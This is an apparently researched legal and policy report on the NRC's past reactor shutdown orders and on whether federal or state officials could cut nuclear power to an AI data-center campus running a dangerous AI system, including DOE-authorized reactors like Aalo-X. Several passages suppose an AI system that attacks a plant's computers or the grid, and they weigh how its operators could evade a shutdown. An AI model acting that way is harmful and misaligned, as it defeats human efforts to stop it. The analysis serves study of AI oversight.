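The day after the orders, Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether the reactors could run through summer and winter, when demand was highest, and shut for repairs in spring and fall. The NRC's lawyers replied that the agency could be flexible about the timing of repairs if the reactors could run without undue risk until then, but that it had "no authority or competence" to weigh broad economic factors such as the demand for imported oil. Once a plant met the minimum safety standards, however, the NRC could reject further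 measures as too expensive for their benefit.

By the same reasoning, a technology company that wanted to keep a reactor running would have to argue that the reactor was safe enough, because having computers worth billions of dollars would not justify running an unsafe one.

Even without Maine Yankee, New England was expected to have about 2,900 megawatts more capacity than it needed that summer. Other plants, mostly oil-fired, replaced the lost output. A modern data center buying Surry's power over the grid would probably have had no interruption. One that ran only on a direct line from Surry would have had at most two days' notice from the order itself, and then no normal supply for more than five months.

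### Peach Bottom in 1987

The NRC had reason to worry about Peach Bottom's operators well before it shut the plant. In June 1985, an NRC inspector saw an on-duty operator who appeared to be asleep. In June 1986, the NRC proposed a fine for errors that it linked to inattention and complacency, and a senior NRC official wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. The company had already received three fines for violations involving staff errors, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

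On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. Investigators confirmed enough of this for the NRC to issue an order on March 31 giving the company 36 hours to shut Unit 3. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and the order kept both units from restarting. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), staff had periodically slept or neglected their duties over at least the previous five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., and managers either knew or should have known.

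The NRC said that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. It did not claim that either reactor had a mechanical fault. According to Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, the order rested on the initial phases of the investigation, and investigators did not send the staff their full report until December 9, more than eight months after the order. The NRC eventually concluded that the inattention was pervasive and had gone on for an extended period.

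A problem with staff or management can shut every reactor at a plant. A campus at a two-reactor site such as Susquehanna could then lose its nuclear supply, even though one reactor could power the whole campus if only the other stopped. Units 2 and 3 at Peach Bottom shared a control room and the same managers, so the NRC had the same reason to keep both shut. The earthquake error also affected both reactors at Surry.

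Philadelphia Electric needed about two years to satisfy the NRC. It submitted its first recovery plan in August 1987, but the NRC put its review on hold in October because the plan did not address the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. The company reorganized its nuclear management, submitted a new plan in stages and revised it in April 1988. The NRC accepted that plan in October 1988, but still had to check whether the company was carrying it out.

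In April 1989, the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The company had retrained its operators and replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. It still had months of checks to complete before reaching full power. The shutdown had cost it about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine.

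The NRC had ordered other plants to shut in 1979, but Peach Bottom stands out because the NRC closed it over the conduct of the people running it.

### Two times the NRC held back

In March 1983, the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 83-02* warned owners of boiling water reactors about cracks in large pipes that circulate water through the core. In July the commissioners ordered five reactors to shut within 30 days for inspection, after hearing that at least 11 others had cracked pipes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. Denton warned that the problem could lead to a major leak and a meltdown. An anonymous source quoted in NZPA's *N-reactors must close* said the owners had refused repeated requests to shut the reactors voluntarily.

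The NRC retreated almost immediately. Newspaper headlines listed in the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card* reported on July 15 that the NRC would shut a unit at the Brunswick plant, and on July 16 that it was backing off. By mid-August, an NRC official was considering a new order for Brunswick. On August 26, the NRC ordered earlier inspections at Brunswick Unit 2, Browns Ferry Unit 3, Dresden Unit 3, Pilgrim Unit 1 and Quad Cities Unit 2.

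The NRC therefore got its inspections sooner than the owners had planned, but about six weeks after its first decision. The reason it changed course is unclear. It later reported the cracks to Congress as an "abnormal occurrence", a category for events significant to public health or safety, so it had not decided that they were harmless.

The NRC's decision not to order a shutdown at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had more serious consequences. In 2001, after other plants found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling outage the following spring. In November, NRC staff drafted an order that would have required the reactor to shut by December 31, but instead of issuing it they accepted a compromise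 that let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water at that spot.

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant and had relied on guidance written for license changes. According to a 2015 NRC account, a jury later convicted a former Davis-Besse employee of submitting false statements to the agency, which means the staff had based its decision partly on false information.

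In 1979, and again before the discovery of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the NRC knew of a defect at other plants and had to infer that the plant in question might share it. The NRC shut Surry before inspecting it, but let Davis-Besse run for six weeks past the deadline it had set. The corrosion turned out to be worse than the cracks the staff had been worried about, so waiting was much riskier than they knew.

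### Speed, proof and frequency

The NRC acted quickly once its senior officials were convinced. It issued the 1979 orders five days after the March 8 meeting and the Peach Bottom order seven days after the tip. Convincing them took much longer. Duquesne Light reported the first high stresses more than four months before the meeting, and the inspector saw the apparently sleeping operator 21 months before the tip. A week is slow for an urgent danger, but section 2.202 sets no minimum period, so the NRC could presumably order an immediate shutdown if it already had the evidence.

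Orders like these would also give a directly connected campus some warning. Operators can trip a reactor in seconds, but the NRC allowed 48 hours in 1979 and 36 in 1987 for an orderly shutdown. A company could use that time to start its backup generators or move its work to another site. The delay would be a serious weakness if the purpose were to stop a dangerous AI system without warning.

A data center's diesel generators would not last through shutdowns as long as those in 1979 and 1987. The owner has to satisfy the NRC before restarting, so the reactor stays shut during any dispute or slow calculation. FitzPatrick's owner thought its plant was safe and still waited five months. An order is therefore better suited to keeping a reactor shut than to shutting it down in an emergency.

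Shutdown orders are uncommon, though 1979 and 1987 may not be the only examples. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC took 71 "escalated enforcement actions" in 2025, but these covered companies and individuals of many kinds, so the figure doesn't measure how often the NRC orders shutdowns. Owners often shut a reactor before the NRC has to order it. In 1979, the owner of Brunswick voluntarily shut its two units over the same earthquake error, and the NRC used a less formal "immediate action letter" for Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. Owners that want a good relationship with the NRC have reason to comply with such requests, but some reportedly refused in 1983, so the NRC can't count on compliance.

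In all these cases, the NRC acted, or considered acting, because it feared that weak pipes, inattentive operators or cracked metal made the reactor unsafe. Its chairman defended the 1979 orders to Congress by saying that the agency was not assured the plants could shut down safely in an earthquake. The customers mattered only because someone had to replace their electricity, and none of the orders was based on how they used it.

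## Whether the NRC could shut a reactor because of its customer

Suppose a reactor is running safely and a private line carries its power to an AI campus next door. Federal officials conclude that an AI system on the campus is dangerous, and when the company refuses to turn it off, they ask the NRC to stop the reactor. The NRC's orders of 1979 and 1987 are little help to them because those orders were based on plant safety.

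If the NRC agreed to shut a reactor because of its customer and relied on its ordinary powers, it would probably lose in court. It also has a power written for wartime that fits the case much better, but only Congress can activate it.

### The argument for an ordinary order

The officials' best argument rests on the NRC's power over nuclear fuel. Enriched uranium is "special nuclear material" under the Atomic Energy Act, and section 161 lets the NRC issue orders to prevent any use of such material that it determines to be "inimical to the common defense and security". Read literally, this provision covers using enriched uranium to power a dangerous AI system. The Act does little to narrow the phrase, defining "common defense and security" only as the common defense and security of the United States.

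The Act's licensing provisions support the same conclusion. Section 103 bars the NRC from issuing a reactor license that would be inimical to the common defense and security, or to public health and safety. Section 186 lets it revoke a license when it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing one. The officials could argue that no commission would knowingly have licensed a reactor to power a system capable of killing large numbers of people. Section 103 also bars licenses for companies under foreign control, however safe their reactors are, so Congress clearly wanted the NRC to consider more than engineering.

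The nearest precedent followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses*, issued on February 25, 2002, cited sections 103, 161 and 186, among others, and imposed extra security measures that the agency kept secret. The orders went to all 104 commercial nuclear plants (NRC, 2002). The owners had broken no rule, and the agency described their response to its earlier security advisories as adequate. It acted because intelligence pointed to a general threat that had lasted longer than expected. The order took effect at once, and the owners had until August 31 to finish the work.

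The NRC can therefore act on information from intelligence agencies without finding anything wrong with a reactor or its owner. But in 2002 it feared that terrorists would attack a nuclear plant, and it ordered the owners to guard their plants better without shutting any of them down. In the hypothetical case, nobody is threatening the reactor, and the AI system would be just as dangerous if it ran on power from a gas turbine.

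### The argument against it

In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered what Congress meant by "common defense and security." The court agreed with the commission, the NRC's predecessor, that the owner of a planned reactor in Florida did not have to protect it against enemy attack. The court thought Congress wanted to ensure that the military had enough nuclear material, prevent private owners from losing it or letting it be stolen, and keep both material and secrets from disloyal people. None of these concerns involves what a customer does with electricity.

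Section 271 of the Act also preserves the authority of other federal, state and local agencies over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear electricity. If the NRC shut a reactor because it disapproved of a buyer, it would be regulating sales that Congress left to those agencies.

Such a power would also have no obvious limit. A reactor connected to the grid helps supply every customer in the region, including some who use the electricity to commit crimes. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and a general phrase from 1954 is a weak basis for power over the AI industry. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. They still respect discretion that Congress gave an agency, which helps the officials a little,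 because section 161 lets the NRC determine which uses are inimical. But a court would first have to accept that selling electricity to a customer counts as a use of the uranium.

The NRC can make an order effective immediately when the public "interest" requires it. The officials might also cite that wording, but it affects only when an order takes effect. The NRC still needs the power to issue the order.

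The narrower reading seems clearly better as a matter of law, though judges facing an imminent catastrophe might be reluctant to enforce it.

The NRC would have a much stronger case for acting if the campus endangered the plant. An AI system might try to break into the plant's computers, which NRC rules require the owner to protect against cyberattack, or the campus's demand might swing sharply enough to threaten the reactor's safe operation. The NRC might not need to stop the reactor, because it could order the owner to disconnect the private line. That would remove the threat from the campus's electrical load and leave the reactor supplying the grid. But officials would need evidence of a danger to the plant, and an AI system could be very dangerous to the public without endangering the plant.

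### The wartime power in section 108

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act, titled *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* in the U.S. Code, applies "whenever the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The NRC can then suspend any license if it judges this necessary to the common defense and security. It does not have to find a violation or a hazard at the plant.

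The phrase "common defense and security" probably has a wider meaning in Section 108 than in an ordinary order. The section also lets the NRC take back nuclear fuel or order a plant to run, and both decisions could depend on what the country needs to fight a war. If Congress declared an emergency because of a dangerous AI system, suspending the license of the reactor that powered it would be a natural use of the section.

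Section 108 also weakens the argument that the NRC could use an ordinary order. If the NRC could already suspend a license for any reason connected with national security, Congress would have had little need to give it a separate power to do so in wartime.

A declaration by the president alone would probably not be enough. Section 108 specifically names Congress as the body that declares the emergency, and so does the NRC regulation that carries it out, *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* (10 CFR 50.103). A president's lawyers might argue that the president can make the declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets presidents declare emergencies and use special powers in many other statutes. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, but that declaration would be an especially poor basis for closing a reactor because his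 complaint was that the country produced too little energy.

Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it enacted section 108. After September 11 it authorized force without declaring war, and the NRC did not cite section 108 in its 2002 order. Congress can move quickly when its members agree, as when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Members would be much less likely to agree so quickly about an AI system whose owner insisted it was safe.

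The government could also use section 108 to keep a campus supplied with power. The section lets the NRC order a licensed plant to operate, and authorize people to enter and run it. If officials thought a campus's AI work was vital to a war, they could keep the reactor running against its owner's wishes. They would need some other authority to make the data center company keep computing.

Section 108 requires the government to pay "just compensation" for damage caused by taking nuclear fuel or operating a plant, but not for damage caused by suspending a license. An owner whose reactor the NRC had closed could sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but a wartime precedent weighs against such a claim. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could move to more essential mining. In *United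 States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation. The government might therefore owe a reactor's owner less for closing the reactor under section 108 than for running it.

### What the president can make the NRC do

President Trump's main order to the NRC, Executive Order 14300, makes it federal policy to support the continued operation of existing reactors and the reopening of closed ones (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump named AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. He told the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits, along with safety, health and environmental factors, when it makes licensing decisions. He also told it to cut what he considered unnecessary burdens from its oversight and security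 rules.

In July 2026, as part of the rewrite of its rules, the NRC proposed a 553-page rule covering most stages of a plant's life, from siting to decommissioning, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*. But the president's order contains no instruction about shutting plants, and section 6 leaves federal agencies' legal authority unchanged. The order would be little help to officials who wanted to close a reactor for national security reasons, because it directs the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to national security and does not mention any danger from a plant's customers.

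The president's power to dismiss commissioners is more useful to them. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. Congress had allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Court had upheld that restriction in 1935. The majority overruled the 1935 decision, holding that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president.

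The ruling concerned only the FTC, but Congress limited the dismissal of NRC commissioners to the same three grounds. Scott Segal, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), said that the NRC and FERC perform "precisely the kind of functions" that the majority assigned to the president. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats commissioners at both agencies as removable at will. According to another National Law Review article, Justice Sotomayor's dissent also lists both among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls the long-term effect hard to predict, but describes such protections as being on "precarious legal footing". Trump had already dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and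 former NRC chairman, in June 2025, before the ruling.

A president who wanted a reactor shut could therefore demand an order and fire commissioners who refused. But the commission needs three members present to vote, so if the president fired three of the five, the other two could not act as a commission until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The president might not need a vote, though. Senior staff can sign orders, and a 1980 reorganization plan lets the NRC's chairman exercise the commission's powers alone in an emergency involving a particular licensed facility. The president chooses the chairman from among the commissioners, so pressure on one person could be enough. The Supreme Court left open whether the president can directly fire officials below the commissioners.

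None of this gives the NRC new legal grounds to shut a reactor. *Slaughter* settled who can dismiss the officials at one agency, and the Atomic Energy Act still determines what the NRC can order. Even the chairman's emergency power covers only emergencies at facilities or with materials that the NRC regulates, and an AI system in a data center is neither. The plant's owner could still argue in court that an order was arbitrary or went beyond the Act.

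The NRC might try to avoid the problem by citing safety in an order really meant to stop the AI system. The Supreme Court rejected a similar tactic in 2019, when it blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census, finding that the department's stated reason appeared contrived. Such an order would be harder to defend if the president had publicly threatened the AI company.

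Still, because an owner must obey an immediately effective order while challenging it, a cooperative commission could probably stop a reactor for weeks on weak legal grounds. A president could also press the NRC to leave a reactor running despite a real safety problem because an important AI campus depended on it. That would fit Executive Order 14300 better than a shutdown would, and it might be harder to challenge, since courts rarely force an agency to take enforcement action.

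### The Energy Department's emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order temporary connections between electrical facilities and require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity. The department can use this power during a war, or when the Secretary finds an emergency such as a power shortage. Unlike section 108, section 202(c) refers to any war in which the United States is engaged and does not mention a declaration by Congress.

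The Trump administration has used section 202(c) heavily, mostly to keep old power plants available. The best-known example is Campbell, a Michigan coal plant that was due to close on May 31, 2025. The Department of Energy has renewed its order about every 90 days, and the plant's owner has spent more than $300 million keeping it open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). The department's web page *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists similar orders for plants in Colorado, Florida, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Washington State. The Pennsylvania orders cover the two Eddystone units whose grid rights Constellation is using to help reconnect Crane.

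In January 2026, during a severe cold spell, the department began using the power on data centers, letting PJM and Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, direct them to run their backup generators. Wittenberg (2026), in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, called this a novel approach because the department had more commonly used such orders to let coal plants exceed pollution limits. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had complained the month before that 35 gigawatts of backup generators were unused. Between mid-May and mid-October, the department issued ten more orders of this kind, for PJM, Duke and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, and extended two of them.

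PJM asked for one of these orders on May 17, 2026, when it expected hot weather to push demand to about 135,000 megawatts while 40,400 megawatts of generation was out of service. Its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) asked the department to state expressly that utilities could disconnect data centers from the grid, so that the centers would switch automatically to backup generation.

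The Department of Energy granted most of the request the next day. Its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) let PJM direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before it cut off customers with firm service. The order required those generators to run when PJM called on them, exempted places such as hospitals and emergency call centers, and expired after three days. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* described it as permission to curtail data centers. The operative paragraphs do not repeat PJM's wording about disconnection, but they let PJM call on utilities to carry out the order "as needed". It is unclear whether that would cover a utility that disconnected a data center over its operator's objection.

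These orders were meant to reduce demand on the grid while the data centers ran on their own generators. They would not stop an AI system unless the generators failed or ran out of fuel. But they show that the federal government is willing to make a data center give up grid power at a day's notice, which is much faster than FERC's procedures allow.

Section 202(c) might also reach a campus with a direct line from a reactor. In a severe shortage, the department could try to require the plant's owner to deliver all of the reactor's output to the grid. The reactor would keep running, but the campus would lose its normal supply. The word "delivery" in the section partly supports this reading, and the order would serve the section's purpose of getting more electricity to the public. The department has a weaker case for ordering a reactor to stop or a campus to go without power when the grid has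 plenty, because Congress gave it powers to order connection and supply.

In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (September 2026), the D.C. Circuit made it harder to use section 202(c) for other purposes. It vacated one of the Campbell orders and held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from an inadequate electricity supply. The risk must also require immediate action by the department in particular, because states have the main responsibility for planning their power supply. A dangerous AI system on a well-supplied grid would not meet that test. The statute refers to emergencies from "other causes", but on the court's reading those causes would still have to threaten the electricity supply.

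The department kept using its emergency power after losing in court. It issued its seventh Campbell order in November, and a group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Howland (2026) reports in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* that the court then rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the ruling. The original ruling came more than 15 months after Campbell was due to close, and the plant stayed available throughout. An unlawful emergency order can evidently achieve its purpose for a long time before a court strikes it down, and the department can issue new ones in the meantime.

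Another part of the Federal Power Act, section 215A, might apply if an AI system attacked the grid itself. Congress added it in 2015. It lets the president declare a "grid security emergency" when a malicious electronic attack threatens essential grid equipment. The Energy Secretary can then, without notice, order owners, operators and users of that equipment to take measures to protect it. Those measures could include disconnecting the campus carrying out the attack. Section 215A would be a better legal basis for this than an NRC order or section 202(c), but it would not cover an AI system that threatened people in some other way.

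### Why a state could not close the reactor

The D.C. Circuit observed in the Campbell case that states decide which power plants must be built, expanded, reduced or shut down. Their power over nuclear plants is narrower. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government can regulate radiological safety, apart from limited powers that Congress has given the states. If Pennsylvania thought that the Susquehanna reactors might release radiation, it could ask the NRC to act, but it could not order them to close.

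In that case, the Court nevertheless upheld a California law that stopped the construction of new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. California said it was worried about the cost of unsolved waste problems, and the justices accepted this as an economic reason. Vermont tried to give its legislature the final say over whether the Vermont Yankee plant could keep running, but in 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the state's laws because it found that concerns about radiological safety had motivated legislators.

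If a state ordered a reactor to stop because it feared an AI system, its motive would have nothing to do with radiation, but the order would probably still be invalid. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that a state could not regulate the construction or operation of a nuclear plant, even for reasons other than safety, because doing so would conflict with the NRC's exclusive authority.

The state would have a better chance regulating the sale of electricity to the campus. If Constellation and Vistra were right in the Susquehanna case that state law governs power delivered over a private line, a state might be able to prohibit the sale and cut off the campus while the reactor kept running. The state would need a law that let its utility commission refuse service because of what a customer computes. The company would probably challenge the prohibition.

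## Reactors built for AI campuses, including some the NRC does not license

The Energy Department and the Army can authorize reactors for their own purposes without an NRC license. In May 2025, President Trump told the Energy Department to use that authority for private reactors that power AI. Officials who wanted to stop one of those private reactors would have to go to the Secretary of Energy.

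### The exemptions from NRC licensing

The Atomic Energy Act requires any "person" who builds or runs a reactor to have an NRC license. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, note that the Act's definition of a person excludes the Energy Department and its contractors. Section 110 of the Act also exempts facilities that a company builds or runs "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The Commission was the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Energy Department has since taken over this part of its work.

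Congress narrowed the exemption in 1974, in section 202 of the Energy Reorganization Act. A demonstration reactor belonging to the department needs an NRC license if it runs as part of an electric utility's system, or if it is meant to show that its design is suitable for commercial use. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Beyond the NRC* (2026) that the department can authorize reactors only for research and its own missions, and that any electricity they produce must be incidental to those purposes. The department can sell this incidental electricity, but Orrick considers it unsettled whether a private partner could sell it on the government's behalf, and at what point selling power becomes the reactor's main purpose.

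The military exemption is broader. Section 91 lets the president authorize the Defense Department to acquire and run reactors for military purposes, and the NRC recognizes this in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*. The NRC normally licenses reactors that sell to the grid, so Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Defense Nuclear Reactors and Grid Sales* examines whether a military reactor that did so would need a license. Orrick says it could sell some power off the base without one as long as its main purpose stayed military. A reactor for a military computing center would easily fit the exemption, but one whose main customer was a commercial AI company renting land on the base probably would not.

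### What Trump ordered in May 2025

Trump signed two orders on May 23, 2025, that rely on these exemptions. In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), he addressed the limit in section 202 by finding that advanced reactors count as research, and so fall under the department's authority, if the department has "sufficient control" over them and they do not produce commercial electricity. He also told the department to start a pilot program outside the national laboratories and to aim to bring three reactors to criticality by July 4, 2026. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which can happen at almost no power.

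Four reactors under the department's authorization met that deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). A fifth, in Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality in August and was the first on private land (Patel, *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, 2026). It is for isotope testing and does not power a data center, but it shows that a company can get the department's authorization without building on federal land.

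Executive Order 14299, titled *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* in the Federal Register (2025), concerns AI more directly. Trump told the Secretary of Energy to use "all available legal authorities" to authorize privately funded reactors on the department's land, partly to power AI infrastructure. He wanted the first running within 30 months, by late November 2027. The department must also set aside at least 20 metric tons of uranium fuel, more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, for such projects. The Army must start running a reactor at a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and will regulate it itself. The Army Reactor Office would oversee it under the rules that McDowell, Cabe and colleagues (2025) describe.

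The same order starts a process for designating AI data centers at the department's sites as "critical defense facilities", a term from section 215A of the Federal Power Act. In a grid security emergency, the Secretary could then order measures to protect the equipment that supplies these facilities. Designation would therefore help keep a campus running rather than make it easier to cut off. Trump's stated aim was to power AI computing from sources that "cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures".

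The two orders are in tension because the legal argument in one depends on the reactors not producing commercial electricity, while the other calls for reactors that power AI infrastructure. A data center doing the department's own research would satisfy both, but one that sells computing to the public seems less likely to. The president's finding does not bind a court, which would interpret section 202 for itself.

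### Aalo's project in Idaho

Aalo Atomics, a start-up based in Austin, is building reactors at the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory. It plans to use one to power a small data center belonging to Crusoe, a company that builds and runs AI computing sites. The department provides the reactor's site and authorizes the reactor.

Aalo's Critical Test Reactor went critical on July 4, according to POWER's *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* (2026). It runs at near-zero power so that Aalo can check the physics of the core and practice operating it. Capacity's *Can nuclear power the AI factory?* (2026) and Nuclear Engineering International's *Aalo targets nuclear powered AI factory* confuse it with Aalo-X, the separate reactor meant to supply the data center, and state that Aalo-X has reached criticality. Aalo-X would be a sodium-cooled plant producing 30 megawatts of heat and 10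 of electricity. In November 2025, Aalo Atomics (2025) expected Aalo-X to be critical by July 2026, so the company met the president's deadline with a much simpler reactor than it had planned.

At the end of July, Aalo had begun work on Aalo-X and planned to power Crusoe's data center in 2027. It was also assembling a full-scale test system that would circulate 60,000 pounds of sodium without nuclear fuel. Crusoe hopes its site will be the first AI data center to run on a small modular reactor. It still could be, but it was receiving no nuclear electricity in 2026.

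The Aalo site has a grid supply. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Aalo Site Limited Construction Activities R2* approved a plan to bring power from the laboratory's substation along 14 new poles. The plan covers Aalo's buildings and does not mention the data center. But Aalo's chief executive, Matt Loszak, told POWER that he wanted to test operation both connected to the grid and islanded from it. Grid-connected operation would require the data center's electrical system to connect to the grid in some way.

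### Who could stop Aalo's reactor

The department's simplest way to stop the project is to withhold permission for Aalo-X to run, as the NRC can with Crane. Once Aalo-X is running, the Secretary would need some basis for an order. The department's nuclear safety rules, 10 CFR Part 820, have long let the Secretary issue a compliance order to a company involved in the department's nuclear work. The order takes effect immediately unless the Secretary sets a later date, and an appeal does not suspend it. But it is meant to enforce nuclear safety requirements, so it has much the same weakness as an ordinary NRC order if the only danger comes from the customer.

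The contract may give the Secretary more freedom. In 2025, Aalo signed an "Other Transaction Agreement" with the department, a type of contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Aalo can run its reactor without an NRC license only if the department has enough control over it, and the department would struggle to show that it does if the agreement gave it no way to stop the reactor. The department could also argue that powering a dangerous AI system no longer served its mission. The NRC could not argue this, because it does not run reactors for a mission of its own. Depending on the terms, Aalo might have a claim for breach of contract, but winning damages would not restart the reactor.

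The department also controls the land and the laboratory's substation. The Secretary could therefore order the reactor to stop, have the laboratory disconnect the grid line, and probably end Crusoe's permission to use the site. Crusoe would be left with whatever batteries or generators it had. At Susquehanna, the NRC, FERC, PJM and PPL each had only part of this control.

The Secretary answers directly to the president and does not need a commission's votes, so a shutdown order could come within hours if both wanted it. The same arrangement makes it easy for them to do nothing. The department is promoting the project it would have to stop, and Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974 for good reason. No independent body could overrule a Secretary who kept the reactor running for an important AI customer.

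A court might also stop the reactor if someone with standing to sue persuaded it that Aalo-X needs an NRC license because its purpose is to demonstrate a commercial design. Much of the evidence comes from Aalo, which describes Aalo-X as the precursor to its first commercial product. Loszak's announcement, *Crusoe and Aalo Form Strategic Partnership* (2026), presents the data center as a way to validate nuclear power for AI work. The environmental exemption that the department used for Aalo's construction work excludes projects meant to show that a technology is "suitable for commercial deployment". The department can reply that nobody has yet run this reactor at power, and that a first test is research even if the company hopes to sell the design later. That is a reasonable argument for Aalo-X on its own, but it becomes weaker once the reactor powers a business that sells cloud computing.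 A lawsuit would also be far too slow to stop the reactor in an emergency.

Stopping Aalo-X would have little effect on Crusoe as a whole. The company's contracted computing capacity was approaching 5,000 megawatts in June 2026, and Aalo-X would supply about 0.2 percent of that.

### Fermi America's project in Texas

Fermi America, a private company, wants to build four Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, each producing about 1,100 megawatts, at its Project Matador campus in the Texas Panhandle. The site is next to Pantex, where the Energy Department assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, but the company has applied to the NRC for a license. Two AP1000s already run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so the technology is much better established than Aalo's.

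Fermi submitted the first part of its application in June 2025 and a second part that August. In October 2026 the NRC issued a draft environmental review for public comment and preliminarily recommended granting the license if the safety review succeeds (*Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, 2026). Fermi prepared much of the environmental analysis itself under a pilot program, with NRC supervision. The safety review was still under way.

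The notice does not specify whether the campus's data centers would also draw power from the grid. The reactors would almost certainly have a grid connection, because NRC guidance calls for one even at plants with passive cooling, such as the AP1000.

| | Aalo-X and Crusoe | Project Matador |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Idaho National Laboratory | Carson County, Texas |
| Company behind the reactors | Aalo Atomics | Fermi America |
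| Who authorizes them | Energy Department | NRC |
| Planned output | 10 MW | About 4,400 MW |
| Grid supply | Serves the reactor site; unclear for the data center | Likely for the reactors; unclear for the data centers |
| Latest status in 2026 | Separate test reactor critical; Aalo-X planned | License under review; no reactors built |

The NRC could stop Fermi's reactors by refusing the license. Even with a license, Fermi could not load fuel until the NRC found that the finished plant met the license's acceptance criteria. After that, the NRC would have the same power to issue orders that it used in 1979 and 1987. It would also have the same difficulty using that power if it objected only to the customer.

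The critical defense designation can cover AI data centers that operate "in coordination with" the Energy Department's facilities, as well as those on the department's land. If Fermi's campus did work for nearby Pantex, the Secretary might designate it. The NRC would still regulate the reactors, but it would be under more pressure to let them keep running.

### Part 53 and later commercial reactors

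Fermi applied under Part 52 of the NRC's rules, which the agency wrote mainly for large conventional reactors. Companies with newer designs can now choose Part 53, which the NRC published in March 2026. Part 53, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026), sets safety goals and gives applicants more freedom in how to meet them.

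Part 53 covers plants that produce power "for commercial electric power or other commercial purposes", so the NRC would still regulate a reactor that stayed off the grid and sold all its output to a single AI campus. Part 53 rests on the same provisions of the Atomic Energy Act that apply to older reactors, including the power to issue orders and the wartime power in section 108. The NRC also warns a plant's contractors and suppliers that it can take enforcement action against them personally, but a data center that only buys electricity is neither a contractor nor a supplier.

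Part 53's definition of an exclusion area may matter more when a reactor is small enough to stand right beside its customer. Every plant has such an area, where the plant's owner must have the authority to control all activities and to remove people and property. Activities unrelated to the reactor can take place there only if they cause "no significant hazards to the public health and safety". If a company put its data center inside this area, the NRC could try to argue that a dangerous AI system was such a hazard. That argument probably goes too far, since the area exists to protect people from a reactor accident. But the owner would still have the authority to clear the area, and the NRC could insist that the owner keep it.

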